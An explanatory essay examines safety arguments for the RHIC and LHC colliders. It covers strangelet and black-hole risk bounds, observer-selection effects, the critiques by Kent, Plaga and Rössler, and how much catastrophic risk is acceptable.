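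Walter Wagner and Kent had written to the reviewers about this loophole. Wagner had also suggested that a positive strangelet might fuse with light elements and grow without limit. For one example, the reviewers calculated a rate per second with about 200,000 zeros after the decimal point. The objection about short lifetimes was valid, though it is unclear from the surviving acknowledgment which of the two men thought of it first. A laboratory that had stopped reading Wagner's letters after his mistakes about black holes and fusion might have missed this objection.

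Jaffe and colleagues had a partial answer. They estimated that such an unstable strangelet could last at most about a ten-millionth of a second, and that the ones easiest to make would decay much sooner. A short lifetime also would not explain the Moon's survival, because a slow strangelet in lunar soil would have as much time to react as one in a laboratory. A dangerous strangelet would have to avoid both tests, for example by decaying too quickly to reach a star and forming only in collisions between gold nuclei.

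Kent found more ways that the stars might have survived. Interstellar gas is mostly hydrogen, and a strangelet might turn into something harmless when it absorbed hydrogen but keep growing when it absorbed heavier nuclei. Or each decay might give the strangelet a kick, until it was moving fast enough to break up in its next collision. Kent was playing devil's advocate and did not argue that either was likely.

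### Why the probabilities do not multiply

Calogero had seen physicists combine several arguments for safety by multiplying their probabilities, and he thought this was a mistake. On this reasoning, if dangerous strangelets probably do not exist, RHIC probably could not make one, and the cosmic-ray limit is also low, the risk is the product of the three figures, which is minute.

Multiplying probabilities like this works only when the events are independent. Whether strangelets are stable, what charge they have and how easily they form all depend on how hundreds of quarks behave in a single lump, which nobody understands well, so one surprise could change all three answers. If a physicist puts the chance that dangerous strangelets exist at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that RHIC could make them at 1 in 1,000 too, multiplying gives 1 in a million. But if there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the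 theory is wrong in a way that means both are true, the combined chance is at least 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times as high.

The cosmic-ray limit should not go into the product, because it is a second source of information about the same event. Calogero gave the example of a box containing one black ball and one white ball. In theory, the chance of drawing black is one half. Repeated draws from the box also produce black half the time. Nobody would multiply the two to get a chance of one quarter. But an eminent colleague had proposed doing this with strangelets and, as far as Calogero knew, had not changed his mind.

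The observational limits also depend on theory. To derive a limit from the Moon or the stars, a physicist has to assume how fast strangelets emerge, what breaks them up and how long they last. Kent warned that if theorists were wrong about whether dangerous strangelets exist, they might be wrong about these properties too, and the limits could then fail when people needed them.

The observations still rule out every version of the danger in which the Moon or many stars would have disappeared by now. The remaining versions can be assessed only by theory. The reviewers called these contrived, and they do require several coincidences, but a single unknown fact about large lumps of quarks might explain more than one of those coincidences.

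### Observers only see survivors

Everyone in the RHIC debate had treated survival as evidence. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that people cannot learn much from the fact that their own planet still exists, because only survivors can look at the record. This bias is called an observer selection effect. If vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to ask about it would be in a region that had escaped so far, and would find a long history without disaster.

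For strangelets and black holes, we can avoid this problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets, from Mercury to Neptune, have existed for 4.6 billion years, and astronomers would know from the orbits if one had turned into a small dense ball. Many stars are more than 10 billion years old. The supernova count also avoids the problem, since people can watch distant stars explode. The Moon's survival is weaker evidence. Dar and colleagues thought that a rapid conversion of the Earth would resemble a supernova, and a similar conversion of the Moon would have killed everyone on Earth.

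None of this works for vacuum decay, because the bubble would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see another region's destruction before being destroyed too. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If decay were frequent, few regions would last long enough for late-forming planets to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Their formula multiplies the number of planets forming at time *t* after the Big Bang by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes in a given place. If τ were 1 billion years, a planet that formed 9 billion years after the Big Bang would be about 55 times less likely to have observers than one that formed after 5 billion.

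The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this and an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They rounded this to at most one catastrophe per billion years. According to the RHIC review, natural collisions would cause a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, so they put the limit for accelerators at 10⁻¹² per year.

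Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the inference contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as one that forms early, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. The extra factor in the formula makes sense only if a catastrophe before a planet formed would have prevented it from forming, which is not true of an asteroid or a stray strangelet.

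He was right about those, but a vacuum bubble would prevent later planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, which thanks Kent for finding loopholes in the first version, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay and on the ages of planets and stars for most other dangers, so the argument holds where they most needed it. Correcting for selection also weakens the vacuum argument very little. Someone who ignored selection might infer from the universe's age that catastrophes happen no more than about once in 13.7 billion years, and the corrected limit is only about ten times weaker. The number of relevant collisions in nature exceeds the number at RHIC by an enormously larger factor.

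The limit of 10⁻¹² for all accelerator disasters is less well supported. Kent pointed out that under the RHIC reviewers' most cautious assumptions, natural strangelet disasters would be only about ten times as frequent as artificial ones, not 1,000 times. Tegmark and Bostrom had given no good reason to be confident, to within one part in a trillion, that those assumptions were false.

### Searches at the colliders

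Before RHIC, experimenters had also looked for strangelets directly. They found none in about a billion collisions at the AGS, and none in ten million to a billion at CERN, depending on the type of strangelet. Jaffe and colleagues said these results could not prove RHIC safe, because the experiments had covered too few collisions.

The STAR collaboration, which operated one of RHIC's detectors, reported in 2007 that it had found no strangelets in 61 million of the most nearly head-on gold collisions. At the LHC, the ALICE collaboration searched lead collisions for a six-quark particle that Jaffe had predicted in 1977, which would in effect be the smallest possible strangelet. It reported in 2015 that it had found no sign of the particle.

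A search through 61 million collisions cannot rule out an event that happens once in 200 billion collisions. It does test the theorists' expectation that strangelets are hard to make. It also avoids the bias that Tegmark and Bostrom described, because a detector could record a harmless, positively charged strangelet and people would survive to see the result. RHIC's years of operation without a disaster are weaker evidence than they seem, because no one would have survived a disaster to record it.

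## Testing a mechanism with layered arguments: black holes at the LHC

In 1999, Jaffe and colleagues used a rough calculation to dismiss black holes from any foreseeable collider as "a pipe dream". The margin was so large that they thought it "pointless to attempt refinements" (quoted by Johnson). Even Calogero, who had criticized them on strangelets, agreed that simple calculations ruled out black holes. But in 2001, physicists predicted that the LHC might make one every second.

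### The assumption that failed

The 1999 calculation was fine for a world with three dimensions of space. In such a world, halving the distance between two particles makes the gravity between them four times as strong, which is too slow an increase for gravity to matter in a collider. It would matter only near the Planck energy, about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ TeV. (One TeV is a trillion electronvolts, and the LHC's design energy is 14 TeV.)

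But space may have extra dimensions, curled up so small that nobody has noticed them. Suppose that gravity spreads into them and the other forces do not. At distances smaller than the extra dimensions, the force of gravity is then proportional to

1/r^(D−2)

where r is the distance and D is the total number of dimensions, counting time as one. With D = 4 this is the familiar inverse square. With D = 6, halving the distance makes gravity 16 times as strong, so it catches up with the other forces much sooner. The true Planck energy could then be as low as 1 TeV, within the LHC's reach.

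Physicists had published this idea in 1998, a year before the RHIC report, so the RHIC reviewers could in principle have noticed and reported that their conclusion depended on the number of dimensions. In 2001 Steven Giddings and others worked out what the idea implied for black holes at the LHC. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that later advances in string theory, in which extra dimensions are central, also undermined the assumptions about black holes in Frank Wilczek's reassuring letter to *Scientific American*.

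CERN's first LHC safety group responded in 2003 with a different argument. According to Johnson, the group accepted that black holes "will be produced" if the new theories are right, but concluded they would evaporate too quickly to do harm. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes emit particles and lose mass, and that smaller ones are hotter and shrink faster. A black hole from the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

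The LHC's safety from black holes now depended on a process that nobody had observed. Adam Helfer, a mathematician at the University of Missouri, argued in 2003 that physicists should take seriously the possibility of small black holes that don't radiate. William Unruh, whose work had helped persuade physicists that black holes radiate, wrote with Ralf Schützhold in 2004 that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation "remains an open question". Walter Wagner cited their paper against CERN. Unruh told the *New York Times* that critics had missed his point, and that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate. Still, CERN could no longer rely on evaporation alone to reassure people.

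### Giving up one argument at a time

Giddings's 2001 paper had caused much of the worry, and in 2007 he began a longer study with Michelangelo Mangano of CERN. They published it in 2008 as *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. At each stage, they assumed that the previous argument for safety had failed and asked what would happen next.

The first argument was that any such black hole would evaporate. Hawking's original derivation of evaporation uses the theory at frequencies where it is unreliable, but later derivations avoid this known flaw and reach the same result. A more general argument does not need Hawking's calculation and assumes only that quantum mechanics applies to black holes. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. A black hole formed from two colliding particles has no conserved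 property that ordinary matter lacks, so nothing should prevent it from decaying.

A black hole that somehow didn't evaporate might be stable. It would often have an electric charge, because it would typically form from two quarks. Cosmic rays would make the same charged black holes in the Earth and the Sun, and electrical forces would slow them down. Giddings and Mangano estimate that the Earth can stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV (physicists give particle masses in units of energy), and that the Sun can stop one of well over 100 TeV. Both would have been collecting these black holes for billions of years without being destroyed.

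That reasoning fails if the black hole loses its charge. A strong electric field can create pairs of charged particles, which would neutralize the black hole. This process, called the Schwinger mechanism, relies on much the same quantum physics as evaporation, so a black hole that neutralized itself but never evaporated would be very odd. But evaporation involves the horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, while the Schwinger mechanism works outside it. Giddings and Mangano therefore also considered a black hole that was both stable and neutral.

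A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth, because it would need roughly 3 million kilometers of rock to slow down. The Earth's survival is therefore no evidence against such black holes. Most of those made at the LHC would escape into space too, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

The basic equation for the growth of a trapped black hole is

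mass gained per second = π × r² × ρ × v

where r is the distance within which it captures matter, ρ is the density of its surroundings, and v is the speed at which it and the matter meet. At first r is smaller than an atom, and the black hole can capture a nucleus only by overcoming the electrical forces that hold the nucleus in place. Once r is larger than an atom, matter flows in like a fluid. Giddings and Mangano chose the assumptions that gave the fastest growth. For example, the black hole absorbs every nucleus it captures, and the solid parts of the Earth flow as freely as liquid.

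How fast the black hole would grow depends mostly on how far the stronger, extra-dimensional gravity extends. If ordinary gravity takes over at about 200 ångströms or less (an atom is about 1 ångström in radius), the black hole would need billions of years to grow, longer than the Sun will last. If the stronger gravity extends farther, growth could be much quicker. This is mainly a danger with only one or two extra dimensions, because fewer dimensions must each be larger to dilute gravity to the weak force we observe.

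For stars they made the opposite choice and assumed the slowest growth:

| Total dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Star used as a test | Longest time to consume the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 300,000 years | White dwarf | About 5 million years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarf | A few thousand years |
| 7 | About 6 billion years | White dwarf | About 80 million years |
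| 8 to 11 | About 100 billion years | Neutron star | About 10 million years |

With eight or more dimensions, the black hole would still weigh less than a million tons after 100 billion years. With five or six, it would grow slowly by human standards, but not slowly enough to reassure Giddings and Mangano, who needed evidence from stars to rule out those cases.

### Eight white dwarfs

A white dwarf is the remnant of a dead star, with about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop a neutral black hole. If cosmic rays can make dangerous black holes, old white dwarfs should have collected some and disappeared.

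Only some white dwarfs are a fair test. A strong magnetic field makes incoming cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach the surface, so Giddings and Mangano looked for stars with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss. The stars also had to have roughly the Sun's mass or more and be at least about 100 million years old. They listed eight, including WD 2159-754, which has about 1.17 times the Sun's mass, a field below 30,000 gauss and an age of about 2.5 billion years, although a separate measurement suggested a lower mass.

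They then calculated how many black holes such a star would have collected, when one would be enough to destroy it. They assumed that all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which make far fewer black holes than single protons of the same energy because 56 particles share the energy. A white dwarf would still stop more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years. With a harsher assumption about how much energy each collision loses, it would stop more than 100 in 50 million years.

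The white dwarfs rule out every case where the stronger gravity extends beyond about 15 ångströms. The Earth is safe in every case where it extends less than 200 ångströms, so the two arguments overlap, and either limit could be off by a fair amount without leaving a gap.

Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs and would stop a black hole within a fraction of a millimeter. But their magnetic fields, which are at least about 100 million gauss, keep out most of the cosmic rays that could make black holes. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered pairs of stars. Cosmic rays would make neutral black holes in a neutron star's ordinary companion, and the magnetic field would not deflect them on their way to the neutron star. Neutrinos from space could also reach the neutron star's surface and make black holes directly. But the first method requires enough protons among the most energetic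 cosmic rays, and the second requires neutrinos that nobody had detected by 2008. So neutron stars could only supplement the argument from white dwarfs.

CERN's 2008 safety report relied on this analysis for black holes and updated the arguments about other dangers. It considered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole, which might make protons decay. Matter slows monopoles so effectively that the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays produced, and the Earth has survived. On strangelets, RHIC's results were consistent with particles emerging from a hot gas in equilibrium, which implied that strangelets would be even rarer at the LHC. The report also noted that cosmic ray collisions with the Earth had already matched about 100,000 LHC programs. Johnson objects that this overstates the case, since the Earth might not stop every black hole. He is right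 about neutral black holes, which is why Giddings and Mangano needed the evidence from white dwarfs.

### Why this is harder to knock down

The arguments of 1999 and 2003 each depended on a single claim about physics, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* criticizes physicists for repeatedly replacing one safety argument with another. By 2008, someone who doubted that black holes would evaporate still had to explain how the black hole lost its charge, why it would grow quickly, and why white dwarfs still existed.

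Giddings and Mangano asked what would follow if one argument had already failed. This differs from multiplying the probabilities that each argument is wrong, which Calogero had warned against, and it does not require the arguments to be independent. Evaporation and the loss of charge involve such similar physics that nobody could treat them as independent.

The last stage is especially useful because the same gravity acts in the Earth and in the stars. Any assumption that makes the hypothetical black hole better at absorbing the Earth also makes it better at stopping inside a white dwarf and consuming the star. Giddings and Mangano found that, in the slowest phase of growth, a black hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times as fast as the Earth. If that phase takes more than 100 million years in a white dwarf, it should take nearly 2 trillion in the Earth. The argument from the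 Moon's survival had no such link, since a strangelet might break up on the Moon but survive in a laboratory.

Some errors could still undermine every stage at once. Giddings and Mangano used a version of gravity that works well for black holes much heavier than the Planck energy but becomes unreliable close to it. An error in the measured cosmic-ray energies would affect the arguments from both white dwarfs and neutron stars. They also assumed that a dangerous black hole would grow until it consumed whatever it was in. If one could devastate the Earth without growing that large, a white dwarf might contain one and still look normal.

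### Plaga's hot black hole

Seven weeks after Giddings and Mangano released their paper, the astrophysicist Plaga (2008) described such a black hole in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*. He called their work excellent and used many of their equations. He was a German government civil servant but wrote as a private individual.

Plaga started from a 2002 model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes evaporate much more slowly than Hawking predicted and radiate more strongly as they gain mass. In Plaga's example, a slow-moving black hole inside the Earth reaches about 1 kilogram in a few thousandths of a second. By then its radiation is strong enough to hold back the surrounding matter, so the black hole stops growing and turns everything it absorbs into heat.

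The black hole would give off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior and equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second. Plaga wrote that if this happened near the surface, it would look like a major nuclear explosion beside the collider. The same heat would barely affect a white dwarf, which already loses about 10,000 times as much.

*Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, a two-page reply by Giddings and Mangano (2008), appeared nineteen days later. The power of Hawking radiation depends on a black hole's radius, and they calculated a power of about a ten-millionth of a watt for the radius in Plaga's example. His figure was too high by a factor of about 10²³. They traced the error to his use of a formula that relates mass to radius in ordinary gravity. By that formula, a 1-kilogram black hole would have a radius of about 10⁻²⁵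 centimeters, but the one in Plaga's example had a radius of 10⁻⁵ centimeters.

Plaga answered that he had used Casadio and Harms's formula for the power and needed the ordinary one only to fix its overall scale. This does not seem to rescue the scenario, because the problem lies in the scale. He had assumed that evaporation was weaker than usual, yet ended up with a black hole vastly brighter than a normal one of the same size, and he did not explain why.

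In 2009 Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, published their own analysis arguing against catastrophic growth. Plaga accepted their calculation but disputed their assumption that the extra dimension was curved on a scale of about 1 micrometer. Experiments allowed up to 44 micrometers, and he calculated that growth could become catastrophic above about 15. This disagreement was more specific than the one with Giddings and Mangano, and better measurements of gravity at short distances could settle it.

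Plaga's second objection did not depend on the Casadio and Harms model. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with masses at least three times the Planck energy, because no one can calculate reliably below that. Plaga agreed that this was sensible for ordinary research, but he argued that the LHC might make lighter ones, which could pass through white dwarfs without stopping if they interacted more weakly than expected. In the case with two extra dimensions, he thought interactions weaker by less than a factor of ten would be enough to leave a gap in the safety argument based on white dwarfs.

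Giddings and Mangano did not respond to this second point, and Johnson found no later response from CERN. Plaga was right that Giddings and Mangano had given no safety argument for the lighter black holes. A black hole that barely interacts with a white dwarf should also have trouble absorbing the Earth, but that is an expectation about physics nobody understands. They found a serious fault in Plaga's main scenario within nineteen days, and they should have given this simpler point at least a paragraph.

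Plaga suggested that CERN raise the collider's energy in steps of about a factor of two, check the data for anything dangerous before each increase, and set up the detectors to identify a long-lived black hole and stop the beams. He did not ask CERN to abandon the machine. CERN did start at half the design energy, but because an electrical fault had damaged the collider in September 2008.

### Rössler and relativity

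Otto Rössler questioned CERN's safety claims on more basic grounds. In a 2007 paper he reinterpreted the Schwarzschild metric, the standard description of space and time around a simple black hole, and concluded that black holes from the LHC were a danger to the planet. Johnson reports Rössler's estimate that the world might end a little more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. That is thousands of times shorter than the shortest growth time Giddings and Mangano could find, even though they chose assumptions that favored fast growth.

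Two major journals rejected Rössler's work. He had expected trouble, writing that the warning came "from a group almost devoid of credentials in the field". CERN's scientists did not answer him formally or cite him in their safety papers. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment. Nicolai found the argument invalid and internally inconsistent. He and his colleague Domenico Giulini set out their objections in two short documents, which CERN posted on a website about its environmental record rather than with its scientific papers on safety.

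By mid-August 2008, at most about a year and a half after Rössler's paper, CERN could point to Nicolai's answer. Asking a relativity specialist from outside the laboratory was a good choice, because the dispute was about relativity rather than colliders. Leaving the exchange out of the safety reports was a worse choice, because anyone who looked there for a reply to Rössler's claim would have found nothing and might have assumed that there wasn't one.

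### What the LHC has shown

In August 2008 John Ellis told an audience at CERN that the best way to end the argument was to switch on the LHC, and that within a few weeks they would know the safety group was right. Johnson points out that this doesn't follow, since a black hole that takes 300,000 years to grow would be undetectable after a few weeks. The LHC's normal operation since then is better evidence against the faster scenarios. It reached 13 TeV, close to its design energy, in 2015, and the five years in Rössler's scenario have passed. There has also been no explosion of the kind Plaga described, which would have left survivors in other countries, at least for a while.

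The LHC's collision data are more informative than the lack of a disaster. Evaporating black holes would produce distinctive bursts of particles, but a search for those bursts would miss stable black holes, which are the dangerous kind. Physicists can instead look for signs of extra dimensions. If gravity is strong at LHC energies, some collisions should send particles of gravity into the extra dimensions, and the detectors would record a jet of ordinary particles with nothing visible recoiling against it.

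The LHC had found no such sign when Sokolov and Pshirkov summarized the results in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016). If extra dimensions exist, the true Planck energy had to be above about 3.5 TeV. By Giddings and Mangano's rule, the lightest black hole would then have a mass of at least 10.5 TeV, but Sokolov and Pshirkov thought the LHC could realistically make one of no more than about 7 TeV. They preferred a threshold of five times the Planck energy, or 17.5 TeV, which is more than the LHC's total energy.

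So the LHC probably cannot make the black holes that Giddings and Mangano analyzed, whether or not they evaporate. This does not answer Plaga's second objection, because any black hole the LHC could still make would be close to the Planck energy, where he said the safety calculations were unreliable.

### A collider seven times as powerful

As the CERN Scientific Policy Committee had noted, the white dwarf argument needs more work before it covers much more powerful colliders. Heavier black holes are harder to stop, and cosmic rays energetic enough to make them are scarcer. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts to match a 100 TeV collider, which is one proposal for CERN's future. That is roughly fifty times the energy needed to match the LHC.

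Sokolov and Pshirkov did some of that work after a physicist at a conference asked about the safety of a future collider. They were funded by a Russian research grant, and CERN had not requested the study. They found that Giddings and Mangano had oversimplified one step and so underestimated how many black holes the Earth would trap. In the 100 TeV case, the same simplification would leave out between 30 and 50 percent of them. The conclusion about the LHC was unaffected, because Giddings and Mangano had already assumed that some black holes would stay in the Earth.

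For the larger machine, Sokolov and Pshirkov could exclude stable black holes that kept their charge, but neutral ones only in part. With seven or more dimensions, neutral black holes would again take longer to grow than the Sun has left, and the case with five dimensions needs very special conditions. With six, white dwarfs rule out the danger if the Planck energy is below 7.3 TeV, but the collider could make black holes if it is as high as about 14 TeV. They wrote that there was "some loophole" between these two values.

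For this loophole to matter, the black hole would still have to lose its charge and fail to evaporate, and even then it would need at least hundreds of thousands of years to consume the Earth. Sokolov and Pshirkov expected that astronomers could close the loophole. Better data on which nuclei make up the most energetic cosmic rays would strengthen the argument from neutron stars. So would detecting neutrinos at high enough energies, or finding old neutron stars in the dense gas clouds near the center of our galaxy, where cosmic rays have much more matter to hit.

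## Stating the result and deciding how much risk is acceptable

The four physicists who reviewed RHIC published their conclusions in October 1999 and revised them in May 2000. Both times they saw no reason to delay the machine. Between the two versions, Adrian Kent wrote to them about what their numbers implied, and they withdrew some of their most reassuring remarks about strangelets.

In the 1999 version, Jaffe and colleagues compared RHIC with cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon rather than expressing the strangelet risk as a probability. They calculated that about 5 in a trillion collisions would have to make a dangerous strangelet for RHIC to produce one, on average, in ten years. If iron nuclei hitting iron at the energy of the AGS, Brookhaven's older accelerator, made them at that rate, cosmic rays would have left about 5 billion on the Moon. For two closer matches to RHIC, the figures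 were only 10,000 and 50,000, but Jaffe and colleagues wrote that these cases still left "a comfortable margin of error".

They measured the margin from too dangerous a level, at which a machine makes one dangerous strangelet on average. Such a machine has a 63 percent chance of making at least one and destroying the Earth, so a margin of 10,000 below that level still allows a risk of about 1 in 10,000. They likewise put the limit that Dar and colleagues had derived from exploding stars 100 million times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC", although RHIC would probably have destroyed the Earth at that value.

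In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent converted the 1999 figures into bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. The revised report contains its own:

| Collisions on the Moon | Bound implied in 1999 | Bound stated in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
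| Gold-like on iron, AGS energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold-like on iron, RHIC energy | None | None |

The later bounds are ten times stronger because Jaffe and colleagues took into account that most strangelets made at RHIC would break up too, which they had left out in 1999 to be cautious. In their most pessimistic model, only about 1 in 50 would survive.

Kent wrote that "no sane person" would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 bound on destroying the Earth, so he suspected that the reviewers were confused. Years later he guessed at the source of the confusion. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, then in the weakest case the Moon should have received about 10,000 dangerous strangelets. Its chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros, which seems to rule out any risk worth mentioning. But if the risk at RHIC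 is 10,000 times smaller, the Moon should have received only one dangerous strangelet, and it would have had a 37 percent chance of receiving none. Its survival therefore shows that RHIC was not a near-certain disaster, but is hardly evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the reviewers had asked for the 95 percent confidence that scientists often use, the bound would have been three times weaker.

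For more than ten years, Kent's own paper misstated the weakest 1999 bound as 1 in 5,000. The law professor Eric Johnson repeated that figure in 2009, then found that he could not derive it from the Brookhaven report. He recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that he wrote to Kent, who corrected the paper in 2015. The mistake did not affect Kent's argument.

In the revised report, Jaffe and colleagues dropped the word "comfortable" and said they would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable or weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. They conceded that no purely observational limit was fully satisfactory under worst-case assumptions, and they ultimately relied on physical arguments that they believed put a disaster "beyond any reasonable level of concern". Yet in their closing sentence they still judged the probability "negligibly small" on the best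 physical assumptions.

Kent accepted that going ahead on theory alone might be defensible, but he objected that the laboratory had made a different case to the public. Relying on theory alone also posed a practical problem, because the reviewers never put a number on their confidence in the theoretical arguments, so nobody could compare it with a limit on acceptable risk.

### What Brookhaven told the public

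Brookhaven National Laboratory announced the result on October 6, 1999, two days after RHIC's commissioning ceremony. In its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), Robert Jaffe says there are "no credible mechanisms for catastrophic scenarios". John Marburger, the laboratory's director, adds that collisions of comparable energy have occurred in nature for billions of years without any sign of disaster.

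Neither man gave a bound or mentioned that a strangelet made on the Moon might break up, which was the main weakness in Marburger's comparison with nature. The laboratory did link to the full report, where readers willing to search could find both. Brookhaven later repeated Jaffe's 1999 verdict on a web page, *Black Holes at RHIC?*, and Johnson found that in January 2016 this page still referred readers to the 1999 report. By then the laboratory had upgraded RHIC and extended its program without a new safety assessment. The published bounds were for ten years of operation and 200 billion collisions, and they weaken in proportion to the number of collisions.

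Jaffe had described the laboratory's dilemma to MIT's student newspaper in August 1999, before the panel reported. He said people will accuse a director who ignores an "absurd safety question" of not taking safety seriously, but will conclude that there must be a problem if he appoints a panel. Martin Rees, who had helped to develop the cosmic-ray argument in 1983, complained in a later book that the theorists seemed more interested in calming people than in weighing the danger objectively.

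Calogero had found his colleagues more worried about public relations than about objectivity. He thought this was because a good scientific paper avoids flat assertions, but only a flat assertion will calm people who are afraid that the world might end. Scientists who know that the public may read their paper therefore feel pressure to sound more certain than they are. He didn't mind if a laboratory's press office exaggerated an experiment's results a little or played down its dangers, but he objected when the same habits got into the scientific analysis.

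His first reason was that muted debate leads to mistakes. Military secrecy had suppressed argument about the effects of radiation on soldiers and civilians, and even in open science Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had dismissed the idea of using nuclear energy as "moonshine". His second reason was that people who catch scientists shading the truth will stop trusting them and will listen to demagogues instead, even on questions where scientists have the expertise. Calogero had also noticed that some particle physicists who joked about the danger of colliders were quite sure that biologists needed oversight.

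The revision of the RHIC report supports his point about debate. Kent could find the mistake because the reviewers had published their calculations. Brookhaven's public statement is harder to judge. "No credible mechanisms" was an honest summary of what the panel believed, and if Marburger had announced a bound of 1 in 10,000, many people would have taken it for the odds of the world ending. But he could have said that theory made a disaster extremely unlikely, that nobody could quantify how unlikely, and that observations of the Moon gave a weaker guarantee than people might suppose. Although this would have led to worse headlines, it would have been accurate and not much longer.

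### Expected deaths

Kent thought that the natural way to judge a bound was to multiply it by the number of people at risk. For the main limit from Dar and colleagues, with 6 billion people then alive, this gives

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

In the revised Brookhaven report, the weakest usable bound from the Moon's survival is 1 in 100,000, which means at most 60,000 expected deaths in a world population of 6 billion. The strongest Moon bound, 1 in 50 billion, lowers that to 0.12.

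These three figures are upper limits on the expected death toll, not forecasts of it. They differ because the physicists made different assumptions about which natural collisions were a fair substitute for RHIC's. They would differ just as much if dangerous strangelets did not exist and the true number were zero, as Kent stressed it would be if current theory is right.

He still thought the bounds mattered, because the reviewers had offered them as reassurance that did not depend on theory. To test whether a bound is reassuring on its own, he suggested assuming that the true risk is as high as the bound allows and asking whether the experiment should go ahead. If the answer is no, another argument is needed to justify confidence that the experiment is safe. By this test, a bound shows that the risk is negligible only if the expected deaths are much less than one, which requires a probability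 well below 1.6 in 10 billion.

Most people ignore a personal risk of 2 in 100 million, which Kent compared to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. He gave two reasons for treating this risk differently when it applies to everyone at once. First, losing many lives is at least as bad as losing one life that many times over. Second, people are normally averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. Together these imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Ord and colleagues apply the same rule to the LHC and point out that it holds whether one adds up expected losses or gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

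Kent doubted that RHIC would have won political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten deaths. This is persuasive, but partly because the deaths are certain. Many people would rather gamble than accept deaths they know will happen, even when the average loss is the same, and they would reject Kent's assumption about risk aversion where lives are concerned. Pollution might be a closer comparison, because officials know that a decision will shorten some lives but not whose. Governments do accept such deaths, though it is hard to imagine them knowingly accepting 120 for an experiment in basic physics.

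Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three CERN theorists behind the limit from exploding stars, told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent quoted this as a warning against trusting the risk expertise of scientists whom institutions pick to defend their experiments. De Rújula may have meant something more reasonable, that the product looks like a prediction but isn't one. If so, he was objecting to how people would read the number, which is still a valid upper limit.

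The weakest Brookhaven bounds look bad even without multiplying them by the number of people who would die. If the Earth has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destroyed, each person on it has the same chance of being killed. Johnson notes that the US agencies that regulate food, drugs and pollution often act when an activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The bound that the reviewers called comfortable was a hundred times higher than that. The CERN theorists' bound is fifty times lower than one in a million, so whether it is good enough depends on whether everyone dying together is worse than the risk to each person suggests.

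### Fast and slow disasters

Dar and colleagues gave a second limit for RHIC, a hundred times weaker than their main one. The main limit applies if a strangelet would destroy a star quickly enough to look like a supernova, or at least within 10 billion years. The weaker limit covers a slower process.

The theorists considered only disasters that would destroy the Earth within about 10 billion years, since the Sun will have engulfed it by then. They estimated that the time a strangelet needs to consume an object grows with the cube root of the object's mass. The Sun has about 330,000 times the mass of the Earth, and the cube root of that is about 70, which they rounded up to 100. So if the Earth would last 10 billion years, a star like the Sun might last a trillion. The star would release the same total energy over a hundred times as long, so it would shine a hundredth as brightly. Astronomers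 could overlook a hundred times as many of these dimmer stars, so the limit on the risk from RHIC rises from 2 in 100 million to 2 in a million.

They called this case "most unnaturally pessimistic", but it is apparently the origin of the best-known number in the dispute, 1 in 5 million per year, which is 2 in a million spread over ten years. According to Kapusta, Richard Posner, the federal judge who wrote *Catastrophe*, took that figure from their work. Their main limit is 1 in 500 million per year.

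Expected deaths are also an awkward measure for the slow case. Multiplying by today's population gives 12,000, but if the Earth took hundreds of millions of years to disappear, nobody alive today would die from it. How much this case matters depends almost entirely on how much one cares about people in the distant future.

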